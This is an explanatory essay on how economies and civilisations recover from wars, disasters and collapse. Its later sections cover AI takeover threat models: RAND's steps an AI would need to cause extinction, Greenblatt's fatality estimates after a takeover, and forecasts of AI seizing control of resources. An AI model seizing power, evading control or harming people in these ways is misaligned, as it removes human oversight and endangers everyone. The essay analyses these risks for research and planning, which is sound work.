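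If peace lasted, output rose by 3.8% in five years relative to countries without a war, which is about half of the 7% loss. If fighting resumed within five years, output did not recover. Most of the peacetime growth came from people returning to work. Capital and productivity showed no clear rebound, probably because investors stayed nervous and firms could not borrow.

That is evidence against the investment boom in Solow's theory, but not against an eventual return to trend. By the usual estimate, an economy closes 2% of its gap each year, which would regain only about 10% of its losses in five years, so these countries recovered faster than expected. The comparison is rough because the losses were measured on a different set of wars from the ones that ended in lasting peace.

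*Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2013) uses more than a century of data from 24 countries to study large falls in consumption, including those during the world wars and the Great Depression. On average, consumption fell by about 30% over six years, and roughly half of the fall was later reversed, leaving consumption about 15% lower than it would have been without the disaster.

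The economic effects of storms are easier to isolate than those of wars, because a country's economic troubles cannot cause a cyclone. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, followed countries after 6,700 cyclones between 1950 and 2008. Growth was slightly lower for about 15 years after a storm, and countries had not recovered the lost income after 20. Two decades after a cyclone more severe than 90% of the others, income per person was 7.4% lower than it would otherwise have been, equivalent to 3.7 years of normal growth.

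Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues (2013) reached a different result in *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth*, which compared each country after a major disaster with a weighted average of similar countries. Only the deadliest disasters seemed to lower output for long, and that result came entirely from two countries that had revolutions soon afterwards. With so few extreme disasters in the data, their method could easily miss a loss of a few percent. But their finding makes it doubtful that physical destruction alone lowers output permanently.

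### Why the evidence points both ways

Comparing cities within a country cannot reveal a loss that the whole country shares. Suppose a war leaves a country permanently 10% poorer, but its bombed cities catch up with the others. Comparing the cities would show a full recovery and miss the lasting loss, which would appear in a comparison with other countries. Miguel and Roland acknowledge this limit. In 2005, income per person was about $3,300 in Vietnam, $8,700 in Thailand and $16,500 in Malaysia. The war may explain part of that gap, but so may decades of different economic policies.

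Studies also differ in whether they define recovery as a return to the economy's earlier level or to its earlier growth trend, and the trend can be a misleading benchmark. Cerra and Saxena found that people were too optimistic about growth before financial crises, so a trend based on the boom years may exaggerate the loss from the crisis. By contrast, a trend based on the troubled 1920s and 1930s would be fairly easy for Germany to regain after 1945.

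The condition of institutions seems to explain much of the remaining disagreement. Japan and West Germany still had working administrations after the war, and both soon had stable governments and open markets. Balima and colleagues find that losses last longer after civil wars than after wars between states, as we would expect if civil wars do more damage to courts, banks and tax offices. Vietnam was among the world's fifteen poorest countries in 1976, a year after its war ended. It began to grow rapidly, by about 6% a year, only in the 1990s, after the government had introduced market reforms.

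A permanent loss of 15% leaves an economy growing by 2% a year about eight years behind where it would have been. If people eventually run out of important things to invent, that economy will reach the same limit eight years late. The delay matters a great deal to anyone who counts only the coming decades, because people would be 15% poorer throughout them. It hardly matters in a million-year future, unless the loss comes from bad institutions that never improve or from growth that stays slower.

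### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A smaller population could slow economic growth because fewer people would be looking for new ideas. Workers' wages rose after the Black Death partly because each survivor had more land. When fewer people share land and machines, there is more for each of them, but they don't gain more ideas, because everyone could already use the same idea at once.

The economist Charles Jones (2022) works out the consequences in *The End of Economic Growth?*. In his simplest model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If the population shrinks by a constant rate η each year, growth slows at the same rate. Starting from a growth rate of g₀, living standards can rise in total only by a factor of

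e^(g₀/η)

With 2% growth and a population shrinking by 1% a year, that factor is e², or about 7.4. Living standards would level off at about seven times today's, while the population shrank towards zero.

Research also seems to become harder as knowledge accumulates. Jones allows for this with a parameter β, and the limit becomes

(1 + βg₀/η)^(1/β)

He uses evidence from the United States that puts β at about 3, which means that doubling productivity makes any given rate of further growth eight times as hard to achieve. At that value, living standards less than double before progress stops.

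A catastrophe that killed half of humanity would halve g₀ in both versions, assuming that it killed researchers in proportion.

| Assumption about research | Limit without a catastrophe | Limit if half of humanity dies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas stay equally hard to find | 7.4 times today's living standards | 2.7 times |
| Ideas become harder to find (β = 3) | 1.9 times | 1.6 times |

*Highest living standards a population could reach while shrinking by 1% a year.*

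In the more realistic version, the catastrophe lowers the limit by 17%. The population decline does more harm than the deaths, because it stops progress whether or not a catastrophe happens.

Progress would continue if the population stabilized at any size. With half as many people, the same inventions would take twice as long. A permanent stall would therefore require fertility to stay below replacement indefinitely, which is doubtful over thousands of years.

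Societies could also postpone the stall by training more researchers. Only about one person in a thousand does research for a living. If that share gradually rose tenfold, the number of researchers would hold steady for 230 years while the population shrank by 1% a year. But the extra researchers might be less talented on average, and a poor society would struggle to support them.

AI could weaken the link between population and ideas much further. In Jones's formulas, new ideas depend on the amount of research done, and AI systems already do some of it. If the amount of AI research stayed constant or grew while the population shrank, the limit would disappear. AI could also bring inventions forward, so survivors of a later catastrophe would inherit more knowledge.

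People might still have to run laboratories, build prototypes or decide which results to trust, and the slowest of these steps would limit the pace of research. AI systems also need electricity and replacement chips, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. A society that lost its chip factories might lose the AI systems doing its research within a decade or two, when it would also have fewer human researchers. If AI had caused the catastrophe, survivors might refuse to use it.

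### Recovering without an undamaged outside world

Nearly every economy in these studies had help with its recovery. Bombed Japanese cities traded with undamaged ones and received food aid from the United States. About 6.6 million Japanese came home from overseas, accounting for 45% of population growth between 1945 and 1950, according to *Demographic impact of WWII in Japan* (2015). West Germany took in millions of refugees, received American aid and had export markets nearby. Vietnam rebuilt with state investment and, later, support from foreign donors.

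Using recent data on war, Balima and colleagues find that neighbours and major trading partners of countries with major wars lost about 1% of output or less, and only for about two years. Foreign aid to the countries at war rose by more than 40% within five years. In a chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, Balima and colleagues (2026) link stronger recoveries to aid, new financing and agreements to reduce old debts.

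A country can import machines on credit and pay for them once its factories are running. If a catastrophe damaged every region, survivors could not rely on loans or imports from elsewhere. They would have to consume less in order to rebuild, when many of them were already poor. Even the world wars do not show how well this would work, because the American economy grew during the Second World War and could supply loans and goods to other countries.

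In Solow's growth model, a closed economy can catch up through its own savings. But the model treats all capital as interchangeable, as if any surviving factory could produce whatever was missing. In reality, a factory that needs a new turbine or more chips has to buy them from a supplier that can still make them.

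## Whether survivors could rebuild an industrial society

Nobody has had to rebuild an industrial economy without factories, suppliers or trading partners elsewhere. After a deep enough collapse, survivors would first have to stay alive without modern supplies of food, water and power. They or their descendants would then have to industrialise again, with more knowledge than people had the first time but less easily accessible coal and ore.

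### Could a collapse lead directly to extinction?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez asks whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. By collapse she means that nearly all of the world's food, water, power, transport and government systems stop working for more than six months. She considers three catastrophes.

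| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Example | Direct extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Pandemic | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Nuclear war | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | War with nuclear and biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

*Civilisation resilience*, by the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, reports Rodriguez's estimate that humanity would be about 90–97% likely to recover eventually if a nuclear war and nuclear winter killed between 90% and 99.99% of people. It warns that there has been very little research on the question. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

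Survivors could at first live on leftover food, fuel and medicine, during what Rodriguez, following Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, calls the grace period. She estimates 4 billion survivors would use up these supplies within several months to a year. In Wiblin and Harris's *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), a podcast interview, she gave a shorter estimate for grain, a week or two if shared equally. The 800,000 survivors of the worst case could in theory live on leftovers for at least 50 years, though much of the food would spoil long before then. A smaller group would therefore have more time to learn to farm, but fewer skilled people to learn from. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez expects at least a tenth of them could carry on.

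Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere if half of humanity died, but if it did, she expects fighting over supplies to reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. A commenter on her post found this far too pessimistic, because half as many people would need half as much food, and they could farm the best half of the land and run the better half of the power stations. Food and energy make up only about 15% of the world economy, so plenty of workers could switch to producing them. Another commenter replied that workers might stay at home for fear of infection, which could shut down essential industries. That is a real danger in a pandemic, but hunger would give people a strong reason to go back to work.

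Feeding people would be much harder in a nuclear winter. In the models Rodriguez cites, a war between the United States and Russia lowers temperatures by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by only 5–10°C in the Southern. Farming might still be possible in Australia and New Zealand, and people on other coasts could fish or eat seaweed until the climate recovered, which would take up to ten years. According to Rodriguez, David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after such disasters, does not expect extinction, but Denkenberger replied that he still considers its probability "non-negligible".

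Very few people would need to survive. Rodriguez puts the minimum for a genetically healthy population at 100 to 1,000, and notes that the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. For extinction, every group of survivors would have to die out. If there are n groups and each has a probability q of dying out, the probability of extinction is

P = q^n

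If survivors form 800 groups of 1,000 people, and each group is 99% likely to die out, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If they instead form 80 groups of 10,000 people with the same 99% risk, the chance rises to 45%. Rodriguez thinks that a group of 10,000 would be at most 90% likely to die out, which lowers the chance to at most about 1 in 5,000.

These low numbers hold only if the groups' fates are independent. If there is a 5% chance of a danger that kills every group, such as a pathogen that persists in wild animals, then extinction is at least 5% likely no matter how many groups there are. Living far apart protects people well against droughts, floods and local wars, but poorly against a lasting worldwide threat.

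Rodriguez also leaves out any second catastrophe that strikes after the survivors have stabilised. One commenter worried that some groups might regain nuclear or biological weapons before they had stable governments or treaties. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse and recovery, is also fairly optimistic. He comments under *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* that collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or to be permanent.

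### How long rebuilding might take

If survivors forgot how to farm, their descendants would have to repeat most of economic history. Florian Jehn, who reviews research on societal collapse, estimates how long that would take by adding up the time needed for three steps.

| Step | Typical time | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging to established farming | 2,000 years | Early farming in the Near East |
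| Early farming to complex pre-industrial states | 2,500 years | Histories of 23 regions |
| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | Falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |

Jehn's estimates for the three steps total 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. The figure for the middle step comes from Wand and Hoyer (2024), who used Seshat, a database of past societies, and found that social complexity in a region typically rose along an S-shaped curve for about 2,500 years. The other two figures are much rougher. For the first, Jehn also draws on the radiocarbon downturns that Riris and colleagues measured, which are only an indirect guide to how long it takes to develop farming.

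All three figures come from places where people succeeded. Humans foraged for at least 200,000 years before anyone farmed. Farming began independently in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, so it may have needed little more than a stable climate.

Industrialisation began only once, in Britain. China under the Song dynasty had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery, but its growth stalled in the thirteenth century. Some historians think China or Rome could have industrialised with better luck. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap energy, high wages and a culture of invention. Jehn is fairly confident that people who still farmed would rebuild complex states, but unsure whether they would industrialise.

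Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, tried to allow for what survivors would inherit. She assumed they would return to farming within years. She estimated that farming societies would then take 10,000 years on average to industrialise without any help from the past, or 90,000 years if Britain had been very lucky to industrialise when it did. She adjusted these times for five factors.

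| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
| --- | --- |
| Leftover machines and materials, but scarcer natural resources | 0.5–1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1–2 times |
| Faster population growth, thanks to hygiene and basic medicine | 1.1–3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5–10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9–1 times |

The low estimates multiply to 2.7 and the high estimates to 90, which shortens the wait to between 100 and 3,700 years, or between 1,000 and 33,000 on the pessimistic assumption. But most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, and Rodriguez calls her view of those very speculative. Without that factor, the other four multiply to between 0.5 and 9, so rebuilding could take longer than it did the first time.

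Rodriguez put the chance of regaining industry at between 97% and 99.99%. This range covers only the risk that a natural disaster kills everyone during the wait. If such disasters happen on average once in 870,000 years, the chance of surviving a wait of T years is

P = e^(−T/870,000)

which is 99.99% for 100 years and 96% for 33,000. The calculation assumes that people who survive long enough always industrialise, so it leaves out the possibility that they get stuck.

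Rodriguez wrote this draft in 2019 and 2020. When she published it in 2022, she added "outdated research" to the title and said she now thought stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main reason was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to current levels. She has not given a new estimate.

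### What survivors would know

The people who first industrialised had to discover what was possible, but survivors could read that germs cause disease and that a magnet spinning inside a coil of wire generates electricity. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, including about 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books last longest. The *End Notes* to William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe The Future* count at least 230,000 libraries in countries without a defence alliance with a nuclear power.

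Surviving objects would save time too. Toolmakers needed 200 to 300 years to perfect the precision metal screw, but anyone who salvaged one could use it to make more. In the 1980s, a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal.

Skills can still disappear, especially in small populations. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its people gradually stopped making bone tools and eventually gave up eating fish. The usual explanation is that most learners end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a small group has too few learners for one of them to do better. Written instructions would slow this loss, but much of medicine and engineering is hard to learn from a book. Even a surviving example may not be enough. Builders largely lost the ability to make concrete structures and did not regain it until 1824, although the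 Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome.

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez argued that the most valuable knowledge is usually the most common. Far more people understand germs than can perform brain surgery, and knowing about germs matters more to a struggling population. A power grid is a harder case because no single person knows how to run one.

This inheritance helps less the longer people take to use it. Modern reinforced concrete begins to degrade after about 20 years. Survivors who kept their farms and workshops running might rebuild within a few generations, while people who industrialised 3,000 years later would find few working machines to copy.

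### Coal, metals and phosphorus

Britain industrialised with coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of the world's most accessible coal. In a 2015 essay for *Aeon*, Dartnell concluded that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult". MacAskill (2022) called the essay the only other detailed treatment of civilisational recovery he knew of.

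Charcoal burns hotter than coal and can replace it in furnaces, but growing enough wood takes a lot of land. Wind and water could drive generators. Researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, only slightly more than the energy that supports one European's current way of life.

Some accessible coal remains. The North Antelope Rochelle Mine, a surface mine in the United States, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. Rodriguez thinks enough resources remain to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure there are enough to rebuild many times.

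In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at about 95% with coal and 90% without it. These are rough personal judgements. If they are right, burning the remaining accessible coal would double the chance of never recovering, from 5% to 10%. MacAskill therefore counts recovery among his reasons for decarbonising. In a review of the book, Clover (2022) expects many readers to find that reason absurd or too abstract.

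If a catastrophe killed nearly everyone and left a 5–10% chance of never recovering, the long-term value ratio would be about 0.05 to 0.1. A straight-line return to trend over 5,000 years would add only 0.0025 to that ratio, assuming the future lasts a million years.

Metals are less of a problem at first, because survivors could melt down cars and girders instead of mining ore. But metal corrodes, and some is lost each time people recycle it. Arepo worries that after several collapses, most of the world's copper, platinum and rare earth metals might be unusable.

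Fertiliser may be harder to replace, since much of the phosphorus spread on fields washes away. Bones and manure can supply small farms. Rodriguez expects mined phosphorus to remain plentiful for several centuries, while Arepo guesses that reserves would run out around the second or third rebuilt civilisation. They differ partly because Rodriguez considers only the next few centuries.

### Why regaining today's technology may not be enough

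Rodriguez and MacAskill estimate the chance that people would industrialise again. But as Arepo argues, a rebuilt civilisation would still have to get through its own time of perils. Arepo counts a civilisation as a success only if it settles other star systems, because a single disaster would then be unlikely to destroy it.

Arepo represents the possible paths as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to every other. Those probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how humanity reached it.

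| State | Meaning | Where it can lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current perils | The period since 1945, when people first built nuclear weapons | Extinction, pre-industrial, industrial, future perils, multiplanetary |
| Pre-industrial | Technology from before the industrial revolution | Extinction, industrial |
| Industrial | Industry, but no weapons that could destroy civilisation | Extinction, future perils |
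| Future perils | A rebuilt civilisation with such weapons | Extinction, pre-industrial, industrial, multiplanetary |
| Multiplanetary | At least two isolated, self-sustaining settlements | Extinction, future perils, interstellar |
| Interstellar | Self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems | Final state |
| Extinction | Nobody left | Final state |

A small version is easy to work out by hand. Suppose each time of perils has a 60% chance of ending in success, a 30% chance of ending in collapse and a 10% chance of ending in extinction. After a collapse, survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding far enough to enter another time of perils. If these odds never change, the chance of eventual success, V, satisfies

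V = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 × V

so V is 0.6/0.73, or 82%. Just after a collapse, the chance is 0.9 × 82%, or 74%. Extinction would lower the chance of success by 82 percentage points, and a collapse lowers it by 8, so a collapse is a tenth as bad. With constant odds, that fraction always equals the chance of failing to rebuild. If survivors were certain to rebuild, a collapse would not affect humanity's long-run prospects at all.

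Now suppose that each civilisation leaves fewer resources for the next. The chance of success is 60% in the current time of perils, 40% in the next, 20% in the third and zero after that. Extinction stays at 10%, and collapse makes up the rest. Working backwards from the third time of perils gives

V₃ = 0.2

V₂ = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.49

V₁ = 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.73

A collapse today would lower the chance of success from 73% to 0.9 × 49%, or 44%.

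| | Constant odds | Falling odds | Falling odds, rebuilding certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success now | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| Chance just after a collapse | 74% | 44% | 50% |
| Harm of a collapse compared with extinction | 10% | 40% | 33% |

With falling odds, a collapse is a third as bad as extinction even if survivors are certain to rebuild. If they have a 90% chance of rebuilding and the collapse kills half of humanity, it is 80% as bad as extinction per present life lost.

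Arepo suggests that the odds could also improve for a while, because people who remembered a collapse might handle dangerous technology more carefully, but expects resource depletion to outweigh this eventually. If depletion is the main problem, a nuclear war that destroys cities is worse than an equally deadly pandemic, which would leave the cities' materials for later civilisations to use.

### Arepo's calculators

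Arepo has published two calculators that let people enter their own probabilities. The simpler one uses the states in the table. The fuller one has about 65 parameters and also tracks how many collapses have happened, how far technology has advanced within a time of perils, and how many settlements humanity has.

One early set of Arepo's guesses gave humanity a 52% chance of becoming interstellar. The chance fell to 28% from a future time of perils, 27% from an industrial state and 23% from a pre-industrial one. Falling back to pre-industrial technology is then

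(0.52 − 0.23) / 0.52 = 0.56

or 56% as bad as extinction. To compare two programmes, we multiply the amount by which each lowers the probability of an event by how bad that event is relative to extinction. On these numbers, lowering the chance of a pre-industrial collapse by two percentage points is worth about as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 1.1 points.

In the fuller model, even a deep recession lowers the expected value of the long-run future. If the risk of collapse during the time of perils is 0.2% a year, a recession that sets technology back ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk. If a collapse would lower the chance of success by a fifth, the recession reduces the future's expected value by 0.4%.

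Arepo says the inputs are guesses and warns against taking any single result too seriously. But people who work only on preventing extinction also rely on guesses about recovery, usually without stating them. These guesses matter a lot. In the worked example, changing only the later odds made a collapse four times as bad relative to extinction.

### Are such collapses too unlikely to matter?

Grilo objects that the calculators add little if catastrophes on this scale almost never happen. Leaving out advanced AI, he puts the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war at 5.9 × 10^−12, or about 1 in 170 billion. He also considers permanent collapse astronomically unlikely, and a future that requires two such disasters even less likely. He would rather judge programmes by how many lives they save per dollar.

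Grilo's extinction estimate is far too confident. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that his model is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, that possibility alone adds 10^−10 to the yearly risk, about 17 times his whole estimate. Grilo says his figure is an average that already includes his uncertainty, but the average can be that low only if he gives almost no weight to the model being badly wrong.

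The figure also provides little information about collapses that people survive, which are the calculators' main focus. A nuclear war could destroy industry across much of the world without coming close to killing everyone.

Arepo may err in the other direction. In a reply to a commenter, Arepo supposed a 1–2% annual chance of a catastrophe short of extinction. That fits Steinhardt's historical count, but the count includes both world wars, which industrial civilisation survived. Industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, so nobody can count how often that happens.

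If the risk of such a collapse is 0.1% a year, the chance over 20 years is about 2%. If a collapse is 40% as bad as extinction, this 2% chance is as serious as a 0.8% chance of extinction. If the risk is 0.001% a year, the equivalent is a 0.008% chance of extinction. Grilo's objection would succeed if the annual risk of collapse were 0.001% or lower, but his estimate for extinction does not establish that it is.

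## How an AI catastrophe would differ from past catastrophes

Survivors of past plagues and wars could usually begin rebuilding once the danger had passed. An AI that caused a catastrophe might still be operating afterward, and it might be more capable than the survivors. How far the historical evidence applies therefore depends on whether anyone survives and, if so, whether they are free to rebuild or are ruled by an AI.

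### What each catastrophe would leave behind

AI could contribute to a disaster without being in charge. Someone might use a model to design a pathogen, automated weapons might turn a border clash into a war, or faulty software might shut down power grids. An AI might also kill many people in a failed attempt to seize power. If people then shut it down, they would face the same kind of damage as after a war.

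| Catastrophe | What remains | Closest precedent | What the precedent suggests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineered pandemic | Fewer people, with farms and factories intact | The Black Death | Population can regrow, but only if survivors have large families |
| War or failed takeover | Fewer people and ruined cities | Japan and Germany after 1945 | Rebuilding takes decades where institutions work and others can help |
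| Infrastructure failure | Most people and machines, but no power or water | Egypt's irrigation works after the Black Death | Damage grows if too few people can do repairs |
| Takeover with survivors | People without power | Native peoples of the Americas after 1492 | Numbers may recover when land and power do not |
| Extinction | Nobody | None | Only another species could rebuild |

An infrastructure failure may be the most likely of these, at least on a small scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks.

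An AI catastrophe could be far smaller than the Black Death. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds further safeguards. Their example of catastrophic harm was a million deaths, about 0.01% of humanity, and they also counted financial losses and damage to democracy.

### Disruptions that wear down the ability to recover

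Smaller disasters could still be catastrophic in combination. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent AI overwhelms the world, from an accumulative one, in which many lesser harms weaken society until an ordinary shock makes it collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

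The mechanism is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose each disruption costs 5% of an economy's trend output, and the economy closes half of any gap in 15 years. If disruptions arrive every 30 years, the shortfall never exceeds about 7%. If they arrive every five years, the economy has little time to recover in between, and the shortfall just after each one climbs towards

5% / (1 − 2^(−5/15)) = 24%

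The gap then stops growing, because a larger gap also closes faster. If the disruptions damage courts, banks and public trust so badly that closing half the gap takes 30 years, the gap's limit rises to 46%. Frequent disasters would therefore lead to the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes only if they also kept slowing recovery or making the next disaster worse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ruining humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, as COVID did. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to be worldwide and to leave no undamaged countries that could help, but it doesn't show that survivors would be unable to rebuild.

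### How many people would die?

In 2025, the research organisation RAND studied whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team concluded extinction would be very hard to cause, but they could not rule it out. A nuclear war started by AI would probably leave survivors, because people are numerous and widely dispersed. A pandemic would be a more plausible extinction threat, though isolated communities might escape it.

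According to Vermeer, none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it, and keep operating after society had collapsed.

Critics reply that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take over. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. Once an AI ruled the world, it could spend centuries killing the remaining people, and it might use methods that the RAND team never considered. These are fair objections to using RAND's conclusion to forecast the outcome of a takeover. The conclusion is more useful for misuse, accidents and failed takeovers, nearly all of which it suggests would leave survivors.

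In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that if AI took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction.

Greenblatt thinks the largest danger would come from the AI's industrial expansion. Its factories and power plants might heat the Earth until the oceans boiled, and people would die unless the AI made some effort to protect them. But he expects that protecting them would delay the industrial expansion by less than a month and lose the AI well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. Ord's estimate of how much the expansion of the universe puts out of reach each year supports this, since it implies that a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion.

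Even an AI that cared very little about people might keep them alive. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that it would have at least a small motive to do so, either from its training or because others, such as aliens it met later, might reward it. That motive might not be enough if the AI was impatient or several AIs were racing to expand.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
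| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |
| An AI that wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |

*Greenblatt's estimates, given a takeover. The second row assumes that industrial expansion does not cause extinction, and the wider death tolls include extinction.*

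The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the remaining cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 51%

One commenter thought an AI that took over was at most 10–15% likely to care about people even slightly, because developers who could make it care would probably also have prevented the takeover. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% estimate of that likelihood with 12%, and keep his 15% chance that a small motive isn't enough, people would be safe from industrial expansion in only about 10% of takeovers. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on how likely the AI is to care, which nobody knows how to measure.

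Another critic expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The critic argues that people would fight back if an AI began to make the planet uninhabitable, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids limit deaths while they work, but deaths could rise sharply if they failed. The critic compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

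This critic gives superintelligent AI a 29% chance of killing everyone or leaving only a tiny captive population, an 8% chance of killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance of killing fewer than 1%. The critic then puts expected deaths after a takeover at 89%, which matches

(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / 0.37 = 89%

That calculation counts an outcome as a takeover only if more than 1% of people die. It leaves out takeovers in which people surrender early or hand over power gradually, so 89% is too high for takeovers in general.

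The argument about resistance is a good reason to doubt that an AI would kill billions merely through neglect. But unlike a crashing plane, an AI could stop partway, ending the killing once people gave up, as human conquerors usually have. If the critic is right, though, few takeovers would leave a reduced population like those that regrew after past disasters, so the evidence on regrowth would apply mostly to disasters in which AI never gains control.

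### What forecasters expect

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other.

| Event by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% | 0.38% |

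Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, which is 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of about 2%. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe, but much less likely to kill everyone.

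Estimates of small probabilities like these depend on how researchers ask for them. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noticed that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. The format of the question may affect experts less, but nobody had tested this.

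Both groups also underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level by then, which is a reason to distrust forecasts that depended on slow progress. But participants who were more accurate on short-term questions did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk.

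The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey asked about slow and rapid AI progress separately. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance that it will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert gives a 10% chance, compared with 15% for such a catastrophe from any cause. The institute surveyed a different group of experts in 2022, so we cannot tell from the two surveys whether experts have become more worried.

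People who disagree about AI risk this century may agree more about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* compares the forecasts of people concerned about AI with those of people sceptical of the risk. Their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction within a thousand years. The estimates are closer partly because this definition of harm is broader, but the sceptics also seem to expect serious trouble later.

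### Comparing AI with earlier events

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff, estimates AI risk from historical frequencies rather than opinions. It identifies groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, then counts how often those events led to extinction or transferred control of resources. The average estimates are a 0.03–4% chance of human extinction by 2070 and AI control of 16–26% of humanity's current resources.

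No invention has caused human extinction, but a record of zero doesn't mean the risk is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical starting point under which, after n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimate is 6.3% if only 7 past inventions seemed threatening and 0.6% if 81 did. It therefore depends on which inventions we count, and Freitas-Groff warns that this choice is subjective.

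Another comparison is with species that encountered a more intelligent one. Averaging over cases such as large animals after humans arrived, Freitas-Groff estimates that 6.7% of species went extinct and that the newcomers took 6% of resources. The estimate that AI is more likely to take control than to cause extinction comes mainly from other comparisons, not from this one. Those include the 20% of resources that governments and companies control and forecasts of how much work AI could automate.

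Governments and companies control resources without depriving people of all say over their future, and an AI might do the same. So the 16–26% figure does not estimate the chance of an AI takeover, let alone a permanent one. But it makes substantial AI control seem normal by historical standards, while extinction would be unprecedented.

### What would make recovery harder or easier

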